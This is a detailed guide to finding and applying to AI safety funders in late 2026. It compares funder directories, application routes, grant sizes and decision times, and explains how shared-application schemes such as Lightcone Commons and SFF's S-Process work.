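# Surveying AI safety funders before applying for grants

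## The advice to apply to several funders, and the directories that list them

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Philanthropy pays for a large part of it. A few big foundations supply most of that money, and smaller funds and individual donors supply the rest. People who want to do this work without a job at a university or company usually have to apply to one of these funders for a grant.

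Grants vary widely in size. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which backed individuals and small projects from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, once gave the researcher Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent processors for a single paper's experiments. It also funded a student to do research instead of part-time jobs. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a 2026 announcement of a new small-grants round, lists conference travel, compute credits and a few months of living costs as things that $5,000 to $50,000 can cover. Larger grants pay a salary, support someone from another profession through months of retraining, or start a new organisation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder in the field, has made AI safety grants ranging from $12,000 to $160 million.

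Funders find grantees in different ways. Anyone may submit an open application, either at any time ("rolling") or before a deadline. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which replaced the LTFF, takes applications at any time. A request for proposals (RFP) is a funder's call for applications on a stated subject, usually with a deadline. In its 2025 RFP, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy set aside roughly $40 million over five months for a list of technical topics. Applicants could request anything from a small amount of paid access to AI models to seed money for a new research group. In proactive grantmaking, the funder seeks out grantees and mostly does not take applications.

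Two kinds of intermediary matter to individual applicants. A regrantor is a person who receives a budget from donors and makes grants on their own judgement. Manifund, a website where applicants post proposals publicly, hosts several regrantors. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives grant money and passes it on to a person or project without charitable status, which helps when a funder can pay only charities.

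### Why apply to more than one

In September 2024, Eevee, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for help with an application for an independent AI safety project (*Any tips on applying for EA funding?*, 2024). Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Caleb Parikh, executive director of EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, replied the same morning with five tips. The first was to "apply to several funders where possible". The others were to describe a concrete plan, even a basic one; mention any tests of the plan so far; explain why a grant beats a job, an internship or a training programme; and show how the work fits into a larger strategy. Parikh added that people get funded without doing any of these things.

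Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was surprised by the top tip. Nanda could see how it helped the applicant but not why a grantmaker would care, and the thread contains no answer. It's a fair question because, unlike the other four tips, this one doesn't make an application easier to judge. Perhaps a fund with a small budget is glad when somebody else pays, or a grantmaker who has to turn down decent applicants wants them to have other chances. Parikh may also simply have been thinking of the applicant.

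According to Nanda's tips, an independent project by someone with no research record will probably not produce important research, and most of the benefit comes from learning and finding out whether the work suits them. If that is right, a newcomer's list should include funders that pay for career changes as well as those that pay for research.

Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, made a much fuller case for applying widely in April 2023. In *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application*, KatSpartz, Spartz and Spartz (2023) complained that many would-be applicants knew of only one or two funders, and that some thought it was "LTFF or bust" and gave up early. Meanwhile, dozens of people who earn money in order to give it away had told Nonlinear that they wanted to fund safety projects but couldn't find any. Nonlinear proposed the Nonlinear Network, where applicants could paste in an application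 they had already written for another funder. Nonlinear would show it to about 30 donors (about 50 in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post), who could then contact the applicant directly.

The idea came from an emergency fund that Nonlinear set up to tide people over after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022 and its charitable money disappeared. With applicants' permission, Nonlinear put their applications in a table that around 30 other donors could read. Together they gave out roughly $500,000. Nonlinear thought sharing the applications had "possibly" quadrupled the number of people funded, but it didn't publish how it reached that estimate.

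A commenter on the post said they had often heard from large funders that everything in AI safety that should get funding already gets it. Nonlinear disagreed and gave several reasons.

- Judging a safety project is like judging a start-up, only harder. Investors in start-ups miss good companies all the time, and they at least find out later who made money.
- Large funders often have just one person review an application, and that person may be tired, new to the subject or biased.
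- Funders want different things, and people from different backgrounds spot different kinds of talent.
- Large funders often have no time for small grants.
- Applicants outside London and the San Francisco Bay Area find it harder to get funded.

Some of these reasons are better supported than others. The one about tired reviewers is plausible, but Nonlinear offered no data for it and said it couldn't find an article it remembered about noise in grant decisions. The neglect of small grants has better support, since the organisers of grantmaking.ai said three years later that they were running their own round for the same reason, that large institutions find grants of $5,000 to $50,000 hard to evaluate at a sensible cost. The difference in aims is easy to confirm from what funders publish. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between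 them, while Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), wants speed limits and off-switches for AI, among other things. A rejection from one is therefore weak evidence of how the other would decide.

Speed is another reason to apply to several funders, and it has become more prominent since. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* (2026) reports that some AI safety funders take months to decide and others only days. An applicant whose savings run out in eight weeks can't wait on one slow funder.

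### The objection about harmful projects

Another commenter asked how the network would stop projects with a large potential for harm from getting money. The LTFF might notice the danger and say no, but one of 50 donors might still say yes. This is the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic person in a group decides for everyone because any member can go ahead alone.

Suppose each donor independently has a 2% chance of wrongly backing a certain harmful project. With one donor, the project has a 2% chance of getting money. With 50, it has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The same calculation applies to a good project that each donor has only a 2% chance of recognising, which is the reason for applicants to ask many donors. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing how many rejected projects are harmful and how many are good projects that reviewers misjudged.

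Claire Zabel, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a Facebook exchange with Nonlinear's Kat Woods that, in her experience, a substantial fraction of rejected applications in this area looked harmful on balance, rather than just poor value. This is one grantmaker's impression, but she had read a lot of applications.

Nonlinear replied to the objection that its donors were already giving money away and that the network only improved their options. It added that people on the Forum would harshly criticize a bad idea, and that the LTFF's managers were fallible too. It worried far more about a "bureaucrat's curse", presumably the loss of good projects to overcautious gatekeepers. The LTFF's managers are fallible, but nobody had denied it. The point about existing donors is weakened by the possibility that a donor who would have given to something else will now fund a project that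 careful funders have turned down. The Forum also seems unlikely to examine every $10,000 grant.

Ordinary applicants still have little reason to avoid applying to several funders. But if a funder says no, it is worth asking why, and taking the answer seriously if the funder was worried about harm.

One commenter also pointed out that grantmakers were already short of time and that applying widely takes up more of it. They feared a bystander effect, in which each funder sees that many others have the application and leaves it to them, in which case applying everywhere could even hurt. On the LessWrong copy of *Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application*, some readers said they did not trust Nonlinear as a go-between, and one wanted a tool that gave Nonlinear no way to interfere with who applied to whom. Nonlinear answered that it made no funding decisions. Its last round was in 2024,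 and newer platforms such as Lightcone Commons have since taken up sharing applications.

### Two lists of funders

Applicants can start their search for funders with the directory on AISafety.com, a website that collects resources for the field. Søren Elverlin leads the project and Bryce Robertson manages it. According to the site's *About us* page, about $100,000 a year from SFF pays for one full-time and one part-time salary, and more than 30 volunteers do the rest of the work. The directory also lists SFF, though a plain list leaves little room for favouritism.

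Each entry lists the funder's name, a one- or two-sentence description, its type (fund, grant programme, platform, incubator, venture capitalist or fellowship) and whether it is accepting applications, with the closing date if there is one. Visitors can filter the entries by kind of recipient.

*Funding* (2026), a development copy of the directory dated 19 March 2026, has 61 entries. Of these, 26 (43%) were open, 24 on a rolling basis and two with closing dates in May. Only fifteen of the 26 are likely to be useful to an individual researcher, and some of those have narrow terms. Of the other eleven, seven are labelled venture capital, and such investors mostly want companies. Two are incubators, and two fund journalism or online content. Some of the closed entries are defunct, including GiveWiki and Lightspeed Grants. Keeping them on the list is sensible because it saves people from pursuing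 a defunct funder they found in an old forum post.

Lists like this go out of date quickly. To prevent that, Robertson (2025), in *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes*, planned for volunteers and staff to check every two weeks whether each funder was open or closed, and to go through the whole funder list every three months. A year later, the site added an email newsletter after several people who run safety projects had told the team that tracking application windows was a pain. Robertson (2026), in *New AI safety funding newsletter*, promised about two issues a month, with newly announced opportunities and those about to close. The newsletter is probably more useful than the directory for someone who expects to apply over the course of a year.

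The other main list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It covers far fewer funders, with 13 in the main table as of 1 November 2026 and shorter notes on others, but says much more about each. The table gives the amount donated in 2025, the number of grants, the expected total for 2026, the number of staff, and whether the funder has a general application or an open RFP. Profiles below the table describe typical grant sizes, recent changes and the ways to apply. Manifund, which is itself one of the funders in the table, warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money appears twice because one funder gives through another.

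Six of the 13 funders in Manifund's table have a general application, but they account for only about 8% of the table's expected giving for 2026, or about $142 million of roughly $1.85 billion. The share open to applicants is higher than that, because Coefficient Giving runs RFPs and one of its teams takes general applications. But most of the money in AI safety goes to people the funders sought out, and applicants can't get it by submitting more forms.

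### What a directory leaves out

Comparing the two lists funder by funder shows how little a "yes" or "no" can tell an applicant.

| Funder | Accepting applications? (*Funding*, 19 March 2026) | Route in (Manifund, 1 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Yes, rolling | Closed in August; the Transformative AI Fund replaced it |
| Coefficient Giving | Yes, rolling | Finds most grantees itself; has some open RFPs |
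| Macroscopic | Yes, rolling | Finds most grantees itself; does not respond to most proposals |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | No | No form, but a public proposal on Manifund may reach it |
| Foresight Institute | Yes, rolling | Call closed on 31 October |

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) entry was correct in March, and an undated copy of *Funding* from early 2026 also lists the fund as open. Five months after the March copy, the fund's managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were winding it up. Where they had permission, they moved almost all of the applications they held to Lightcone Commons. The fortnightly checks should catch such a change on the live site, but they don't help someone working from a saved copy or a friend's spreadsheet.

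The listings for Coefficient Giving and Macroscopic have a different problem, which updating the directory would not fix. Both funders accept applications in some sense. According to the directory, most of Coefficient's funding comes from its own research, but a reader who filters for open funders and skims the results will still group it with the Transformative AI Fund, where submitting a form is the normal way to get a grant. The Macroscopic listing is the worse of the two, since an applicant could spend a weekend on a proposal and never hear back.

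Many people will make the opposite error with the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools several donors' money for urgent work. It has no application form, so "no" is accurate, and they will cross it off. But Manifund's *Find funding, fast* recommends it as one of the quicker funders, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, where anyone can post a proposal.

For these reasons, a directory can help an applicant build a list of funders but is a bad basis for deciding where to spend a week of writing. Before choosing, an applicant should read the funder's page and then its application form, because the two don't always agree. For example, the Transformative AI Fund gives its usual response time as six to eight weeks, but in November 2026 it warned of longer delays on its form.

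Eligibility is the first thing to check. The software company Mercor announced a $5 million safety fund with rolling applications in September 2026, but it pays only institutions in the US and UK, so independent researchers aren't eligible. The March directory listed a fund that BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offered only to people who had finished one of its courses. The next things to check are the usual grant size, the subjects the funder will consider, and whether it can pay an individual directly or needs a fiscal sponsor. If the funder's page says it does not take unsolicited proposals, a short email is a better choice than a full application.

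It also helps to check what a funder has paid for recently. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that the money seems never to have materialised and that the figure is no longer on the fund's website. Many funders publish their grants, and since August 2026 Manifund has also run Trace, a searchable database of more than 4,900 AI safety grants. If a fund's latest grant to an individual is two years old, the applicant should contact the fund before filling in an application.

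## Which funders an individual could apply to in late 2026

On 1 November 2026, someone with no organisation and no contacts among funders could apply for AI safety money in three ways: by filling in a funder's form, posting a public proposal on Manifund, or entering a round in which several funders choose grants together.

The table lists funders in that order, followed by those that mostly find their own grantees and two funds linked to AI companies. It relies mainly on Manifund's bulletin of 1 November. The sizes and times for BlueDot Impact, which began making grants on a large scale in 2026, come from BlueDot's *Grants* and its programme pages.

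| Funder | Who may apply | Grant size | Stated decision time | Status on 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Individuals and small projects | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | Open, rolling |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Individuals moving into the field full-time | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks | Open, rolling |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | New projects and organisations | $20,000–$200,000 | About 4 weeks | Open, rolling |
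| GTR AI Safety Fund | Individuals and early-stage organisations | Not published | First response within 21 days | Open, rolling |
| Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) | Individuals, new organisations, existing ones with a new project | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks, with a warning of delays | Open, rolling |
| ILIAD | Research projects in foundational alignment, including individuals' | Not published | Not published | Open, rolling |
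| Manifund | Anyone willing to post a public proposal | Up to $500,000 | Sometimes days | Open, rolling |
| Falcon Fund (on Manifund) | Anyone willing to post a public proposal | Mostly $25,000–$150,000 | About a week | Open, rolling |
| Lightcone Commons | Individuals, charities and companies | Not published | About two months planned for the first round | Open; second round due to close in mid-December |
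| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Mainly organisations | Not published | Not published | Speculation Grants open; main round closed in April |
| Coefficient Giving | Depends on the call | $12,000–$160 million | Within 3 months for most capacity-building applications | Some calls open; career programme closed |
| Longview Philanthropy | Nobody, unless it has a call open | Not published | None | No open call |
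| Macroscopic | Anyone, by email | $100,000–$15 million | None; most emails get no reply | No form |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Nobody directly | Not published | None | No form; reads Manifund proposals |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Nobody at present | Not published | None | Winding down |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nobody | Not published | None | No route for safety work |

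The decision times do not all measure the same thing. BlueDot's five days is an average of its past decisions. GTR's 21 days is a target for a first response, which may only be an invitation to a call. The fund was seven weeks old when Manifund recorded that target.

A funder's maximum grant can also be much larger than its typical one. According to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, the programme has awarded $4.3 million across 1,362 grants, an average of about $3,200, so a request for the full $20,000 would be unusual. BlueDot also can't send money to 23 countries, including India, China and Russia.

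### The largest budgets are the hardest to reach

BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and TAIF are among the simplest funders to apply to. Manifund estimates they will give away about $33 million in total in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than ten times as much, in August alone, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's table lists no general application for any of the five funders with the largest expected totals for 2026: Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, which funds safety work mainly in Europe and Asia.

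Limited staff time explains part of this. Coefficient says it is the main limit on its growth, and it makes small grants unattractive. Some money from large funders still reaches individuals indirectly. In 2025, Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, which makes small grants.

### Funders with an open form

BlueDot's Rapid Grants have the shortest application form, which takes about 15 minutes. The money can cover living costs, computing, travel or a meetup. Applicants don't need to have taken a BlueDot course, but those who have, or who are already active in the field, are more likely to get a grant.

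BlueDot asks applicants for its *Career Transition Grants* to prepare evidence of recent work, milestones, a simple budget and a "theory of change", an account of how the work could eventually reduce catastrophic risk. The form takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot may also ask for an interview. Grantees send weekly updates, can't hold another job, even part-time, and must return any unspent money if they find a full-time job. BlueDot's Seed Grants pay for the first six to twelve months of a new project or organisation. An applicant who picks the wrong programme loses little, because BlueDot redirects applications.

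On 4 September 2026, BlueDot also took over Coefficient Giving's programme for career development and transitions. Applicants should now hear back sooner, since Coefficient aimed to reply in six weeks, but BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a PhD. Coefficient's *Career development and transition funding* offered money for graduate study and took applicants from any country, and one of its past grantees studied part-time. Alexandra Souly, a software engineer, used her Coefficient grant for a master's in machine learning and later joined the UK AI Security Institute, where she tests AI models. Someone in her position now would have to persuade BlueDot to make an exception.

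The GTR AI Safety Fund belongs to the Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million to it in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. Applicants submit a proposal of one to three pages and a CV. The fund's subjects include loss of control over AI, cybersecurity, concentration of power and ways to verify international agreements. GTR says it funds people at any career stage rather than set projects, though the four past grantees Manifund names are all organisations. Without published grant sizes, an applicant can't tell whether $60,000 is a large request.

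TAIF is the obvious place to apply with a small technical project that doesn't fit BlueDot's programmes. It mainly funds technical safety and governance, along with forecasting and work that brings people into the field. Its seed grant of about $0.9 million would cover only 15 grants of $60,000, although EA Funds is trying to raise several times more. On 1 November it had one full-time grantmaker, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, and two part-time advisers. With so few people, a busy month could easily delay all applicants. None of TAIF's grants were public by then, so outsiders couldn't check how quickly it made decisions or what kinds of projects it tended to fund. EA Funds has promised a first report before the end of 2026.

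### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

TAIF's predecessor, the LTFF, closed because its managers no longer wanted to run it. In EA Funds' August 2026 announcement, the outgoing lead said that few others funded AI safety when the LTFF started in 2017, but several funders now make many grants for technical work, career changes and policy. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. One of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons.

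The other main reason was legal, and it matters more to individual applicants. EA Funds is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which bears the legal risk of the grants. Most LTFF grants caused no difficulty, but some of those the lead was keenest on went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy advocacy. Many of these took a disproportionate amount of time and created extra risk for CEA. The lead had started to choose grants with CEA's limits in mind.

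TAIF is also part of CEA. EA Funds says that all these grants remain within TAIF's scope and that it is working on better procedures. Still, grants to researchers with no legal entity are one of the kinds that caused the trouble, so they may be delayed further.

The LTFF had slowed down well before it closed. Manifund puts the fund's giving at $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, across 20 grants. The fund had about $3.7 million left at the end. Roughly $2.8 million of it was for existing applicants and other projects aimed at the long-term future, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round. The other $0.9 million became TAIF's seed grant.

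### Manifund, its regrantors and AISTOF

Anyone can put money into a proposal on Manifund. From January to 1 November 2026, around 167 projects received $7.05 million, an average of about $42,000. An unknown applicant most needs to convince the regrantors, because they can decide alone. In July 2026 Manifund named three of them, Ryan Kidd, Gavin Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, as the first reviewers for grantmaking.ai's small-grants round.

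Abramovitch also leads the Falcon Fund, which renewed its call for proposals on 29 September 2026 with $500,000 to give, enough for at most eight grants of $60,000. It aims to decide in about a week. In July, Manifund listed $10,000 grants from the researcher Leo Gao, who wanted unusual, ambitious ideas and no "academia grantspeak". Gao had made ten of these grants by then.

AISTOF, which JueYan Zhang founded in 2023, is another reason to post a proposal on Manifund. Its account there shows 28 grants in 2026 up to 1 November, totalling $2.77 million and averaging about $99,000. That total equals roughly two-fifths of all the money donated on the site in that period. However, AISTOF gives most of its money through other channels, and posting a proposal doesn't guarantee that Zhang will read it.

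Everything on Manifund is public, so a researcher whose plan describes a dangerous capability in detail, or whose employer doesn't know they are leaving, should apply through a private form instead.

### Funders that mostly choose their own grantees

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, up from $351 million in 2025. It has also become faster. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. But it expects to "keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones", because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets.

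Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes a rolling call for courses, events, groups, media and similar projects. The call is open to individuals and to part-time work, but it is not primarily for research itself. Most decisions take up to three months. The team that runs the call also takes general applications for work that serves its goals but fits none of its programmes.

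Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders of ambitious new safety initiatives. Grants start at $200,000, and Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that look AI-generated. A researcher who wants to work alone for nine months has no reason to present the plan as an organisation in order to apply.

Longview moves most of its money by recommending grants to the wealthy donors it advises. It sometimes opens calls for applications but had none open on 1 November. Macroscopic accepts emails, but its grants start at $100,000. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, is more promising for an individual. It offers career transition grants of up to $500,000, but applicants can only ask by email.

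### Money from AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund used to be the main shared grant scheme of the large AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set it up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. Its last funding call closed in January 2025, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. It has since given more than $5 million to 11 grantees, all universities, companies or nonprofits. The remaining money is reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

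The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has far more money to give. In June 2026 it was finalising over $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models. By 1 November it had not published a list of those grants or a way to apply for one.

Companies also pay into other organisations' funding calls. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Applicants can look for its calls on the Institute's website. Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences and others in a call on the safety of systems with many AI agents. That call offered up to $1 million per project and closed in August 2026.

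Computing credits are useful for experiments but don't cover living costs, so it helps to check whether a company is offering cash, credits or a job before applying. Dina (2026) reported in October, in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, that Nvidia's $250 million pledge was for computing through its cloud partners and that the company had yet to agree any details.

Anthropic and OpenAI have at various times run fellowships and given researchers free use of their models. A fellowship pays the researcher but may require them to move, start on a fixed date or work on the host's topics. On 1 November, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation, was advertising up to three similar fellowships for 2027 at $160,000, with priority for applications received by 15 December.

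Some company calls are quick and require little paperwork. Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, required a one-page summary and CVs for its *Safety Research Grants* by 25 September, with review within a week of the deadline. An individual could miss a call like that by not hearing about it in time.

### An example: $60,000 for nine months

Suppose a researcher wants $60,000 for nine months of full-time technical safety work. They have some work to show and live in a country BlueDot can pay, but they have no company, charity or university to receive the money. On the terms published by 1 November 2026, they could apply to these funders now, with the fastest first:

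1. The Falcon Fund, through a Manifund proposal, in about a week. The amount is within its usual range, and regrantors and AISTOF can see the same proposal.
2. BlueDot's Career Transition Grants, in about two weeks. By Manifund's count, the 95 grants made by 1 November averaged just under $60,000, so the request is ordinary. The researcher must show how the nine months would move them into the field or set them up for lasting independent work. If the request is really for a new project, a Seed Grant fits better and takes about four weeks.
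3. GTR, with a first response in about three weeks. A final decision could take longer.
4. TAIF, in six to eight weeks or more. The size and subject both fit.
5. Lightcone Commons, probably in about two months, depending on the date of the next round. It can import a Manifund proposal, so it adds little work.

If the work is theoretical, ILIAD belongs on the list as well. It comes last only because it publishes no decision time.

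Halcyon Futures is worth a short email that links to the proposal and explains in a sentence why the researcher is changing careers. The Manifund proposal is the recommended way to reach AISTOF, so the researcher doesn't need to contact the fund separately at first.

The researcher can leave out the others:

- Coefficient's capacity-building call is not meant for technical research, and Project Tailwind wants founders.
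- Macroscopic's smallest grants are too big, and it seldom replies.
- Longview has no open call, and Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests.
- SFF recommended all 115 grants in its 2026 main round to organisations, so an individual would probably need a fiscal sponsor first.
- Mercor pays only institutions.
- The Frontier Model Forum and the OpenAI Foundation have no open applications.

If the researcher is about to run out of money, they could first apply for a shorter period. Three months at the same monthly rate costs $20,000, the maximum for a Rapid Grant, and BlueDot usually decides on Rapid Grants within a week. That is far above the average Rapid Grant, so the application needs a clear result that the researcher can reach in three months. They should also set some money aside for tax, because BlueDot doesn't treat its career grants as a salary and tells grantees to get their own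 tax advice. The $60,000 may therefore cover fewer than nine months.

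## How one application reaches several funders

In 2026, an applicant could get an offer from a funder they had never contacted. The Nonlinear Network tried to arrange this in 2023. Its main successor is Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026. Several funders read the same applications there and split the cost of the ones they like.

### Sharing with the applicant's consent

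According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, if an LTFF applicant's proposal was moved to Lightcone Commons with their permission, they got an email and didn't have to reapply. With the same permission, the LTFF's managers could also pass a promising application to TAIF, even if they had decided not to fund it. If an applicant refused permission, only the LTFF could consider their application, and it was spending its remaining money.

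Lightcone Commons has also imported recent applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, tells these applicants to look for an email explaining how to edit their imported copy. The copy is worth updating because it may be months old and may include costs that someone else has since covered. Lightcone's own form has four required parts: the work, the use of the money, the people involved and logistical details. Applicants can edit it after submitting. Habryka asks them not to send overlapping applications, so a researcher whose Manifund proposal has already been imported should edit that copy instead of writing another.

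Any regrantor or donor can read a proposal on Manifund. Funders join Lightcone's narrower group of readers after a call with Habryka, who wants them to treat applicants' information as sensitive and to think there is a real chance they will give at least $50,000 in the coming round.

Habryka encourages evaluators to share their notes on an application with all the other evaluators and funders, but applicants can't read these notes. If an evaluator makes a comment widely visible, evaluators in later rounds will see it too, so a careless first application could hurt an applicant for longer than one round.

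Lightcone's staff screen each application first. They attach ratings of one to five stars, subject tags and a score from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Evaluators then choose what to read, so the first few lines of an application should make sense to someone deciding whether to read the rest. One commenter asked how much the staff's own criteria would affect where the money goes, and outsiders can't yet tell.

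### The S-Process, step by step

Lightcone took over the S-Process from SFF. In an ordinary foundation, a donor sets the direction and the staff choose the grants. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* describes the alternative, in which several evaluators each work out what they would do with any given budget and then compete for the donors' confidence. A round on Lightcone runs roughly like this:

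1. Each evaluator ranks projects by how much good the next dollar would do.
2. Each funder decides which evaluators to follow, and how much money to send through one before another becomes the better choice. Funders can also rank projects themselves.
3. Software spends each budget from the top of its owner's ranking downwards. Participants who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets.
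4. Funders look at the result. If one of them changes a budget or ranking, the others get a chance to respond. The round ends once every funder has approved.

Evaluators consider the value of each additional dollar because that value changes as a grant grows. An evaluator might think the first $20,000 for a project would do more good than anything else in the round, because it pays for a decisive pilot study, but see little use for money beyond $60,000. The project then gets money only until the next dollar would do more good in another project.

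In Habryka's example of cost-splitting, funder A would give a project up to $100,000 and funder B up to $150,000. Suppose A has a budget of $10 million and B has $5 million.

| Part of the grant | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, split two to one | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| Last $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | About $66,700 | About $83,300 |

The project gets $150,000, although the two limits add up to $250,000. B would have paid the full $150,000 alone, so A's interest leaves B about $66,700 more to spend on other projects. A second interested funder therefore does more to secure a grant than to enlarge it, and much of the benefit goes to other applicants. Evaluators can also fund more projects than they expect, so Habryka tells them to rank more than their budgets would cover.

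A funder could hide its interest in a project and let the others pay. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that people can game the system somewhat but thinks it would be obvious if they did. Mowshowitz writes a newsletter about AI, has evaluated grants for SFF four times, and is now a Lightcone evaluator.

No funder or evaluator on Lightcone can veto a grant that another funder wants to make, so an applicant needs to convince only one funder. This helps people with unusual projects, but it doesn't address the unilateralist's curse.

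Lightcone normally adds a 5% fee on top of each grant, so the fee doesn't reduce what the applicant receives. It also offers fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work counts as charitable. Habryka tells applicants to expect the money within a month of the decision, but funders have two months to send it, so planning for two is safer.

### Early grants are advances

An applicant who can't wait for a funding round may get money sooner from one of SFF's Speculators, who each have their own budget. According to SFF (2025), about 40 Speculators had roughly $20 million between them, and any one could approve a Speculation Grant. A grant can come as soon as a week after the request, but there is no deadline for a decision. A Speculation Grant is also the usual way into the main round. Manifund reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

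SFF subtracts an organisation's early Speculation Grant from whatever the next round recommends for it. If an organisation has received $50,000 and the round recommends $120,000, it gets another $70,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, it gets nothing more but keeps the full $50,000. In the 2024 round, SFF had already paid out $3.99 million of the recommended money as Speculation Grants. Some organisations had also received a total of $0.85 million more than the round later recommended for them.

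The round also affects how much a Speculator can give next. In SFF's worked example, a Speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant. The round's evaluators value the grant highly, so SFF adds $99,000 to the Speculator's budget, bringing it to $249,000. SFF adds less for a grant the evaluators value less. Speculators therefore have a reason to back projects they expect the evaluators to like, so the Speculators' and evaluators' opinions of an application aren't independent.

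Lightcone's direct grants work in much the same way. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round refills the grantor's budget. If the project wins $60,000, the applicant receives another $50,000. If it wins nothing, the applicant keeps the $10,000 and the grantor has less to give. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but he eventually wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

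Applicants who subtract an early grant from their request can end up with too little, because the round deducts that grant automatically. For example, someone who needs $60,000 and has received $10,000 early might lower their request to $50,000. If the round agrees to $50,000, it deducts the $10,000 again and pays $40,000, so they end up with $50,000 in total. They should leave the request at $60,000 and state that it includes the early grant. Nobody automatically deducts money from an unrelated funder such as BlueDot, so the applicant should lower the request by that amount.

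### SFF's 2026 round under strain

SFF published the recommendations from its main round on 30 September 2026, more than five months after applications closed. By Manifund's count, the 115 grants came to $63.13 million, an average of about $549,000. Jaan Tallinn is paying $34.10 million, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz is paying the other $29.03 million. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna also supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. SFF had estimated $14–28 million for the whole round. Its Freedom Track, one of three, received $31.22 million against an estimate of $2–4 million, so applicants had little basis for guessing how much money was available.

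SFF allotted each evaluator about 30 hours. Mowshowitz, who has consistently spent more than the allotted time on SFF rounds, faced more than 200 applications and wrote that the process was "clearly breaking down". Another evaluator, Zach, reported in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that SFF asked them to score 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. Zach believed they had read none of the applications in full, and evaluators often worked from AI summaries.

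Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF, replied that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but only had to form opinions on 50. That is more manageable but still tight, since spending a minute on each of the 200 would leave about half an hour for each of the 50, minus any time spent in meetings.

Evaluators also had trouble expressing their views in the software. Zach noticed that a colleague had set the value of any money beyond $1.7 million to zero for every applicant. The colleague changed the setting after Zach objected. Someone who thought they might be that colleague commented that the figure had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism. Few individuals will ask for that much, but an evaluator could make the same kind of mistake at $50,000.

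An evaluator's support did not guarantee a grant. On 9 September, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that SFC had not carried forward some applications that evaluators had recommended. SFC can refuse to handle a grant, most likely when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. SFC asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants for SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). It first told evaluators that the panel could veto grants, but later called this a miscommunication. Projects close to public advocacy seem most at risk of losing a recommended grant. Zach mentioned policies meant to limit advocacy's share of the money, and SFC doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

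SFF can also withdraw a recommendation after publishing it. On 3 October, three days after the announcement, it withdrew its recommendation to the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements that it found contrary to its values. It had already paid Wentworth a Speculation Grant. Being on a list of recommendations is therefore not enough reason for an applicant to resign from a job.

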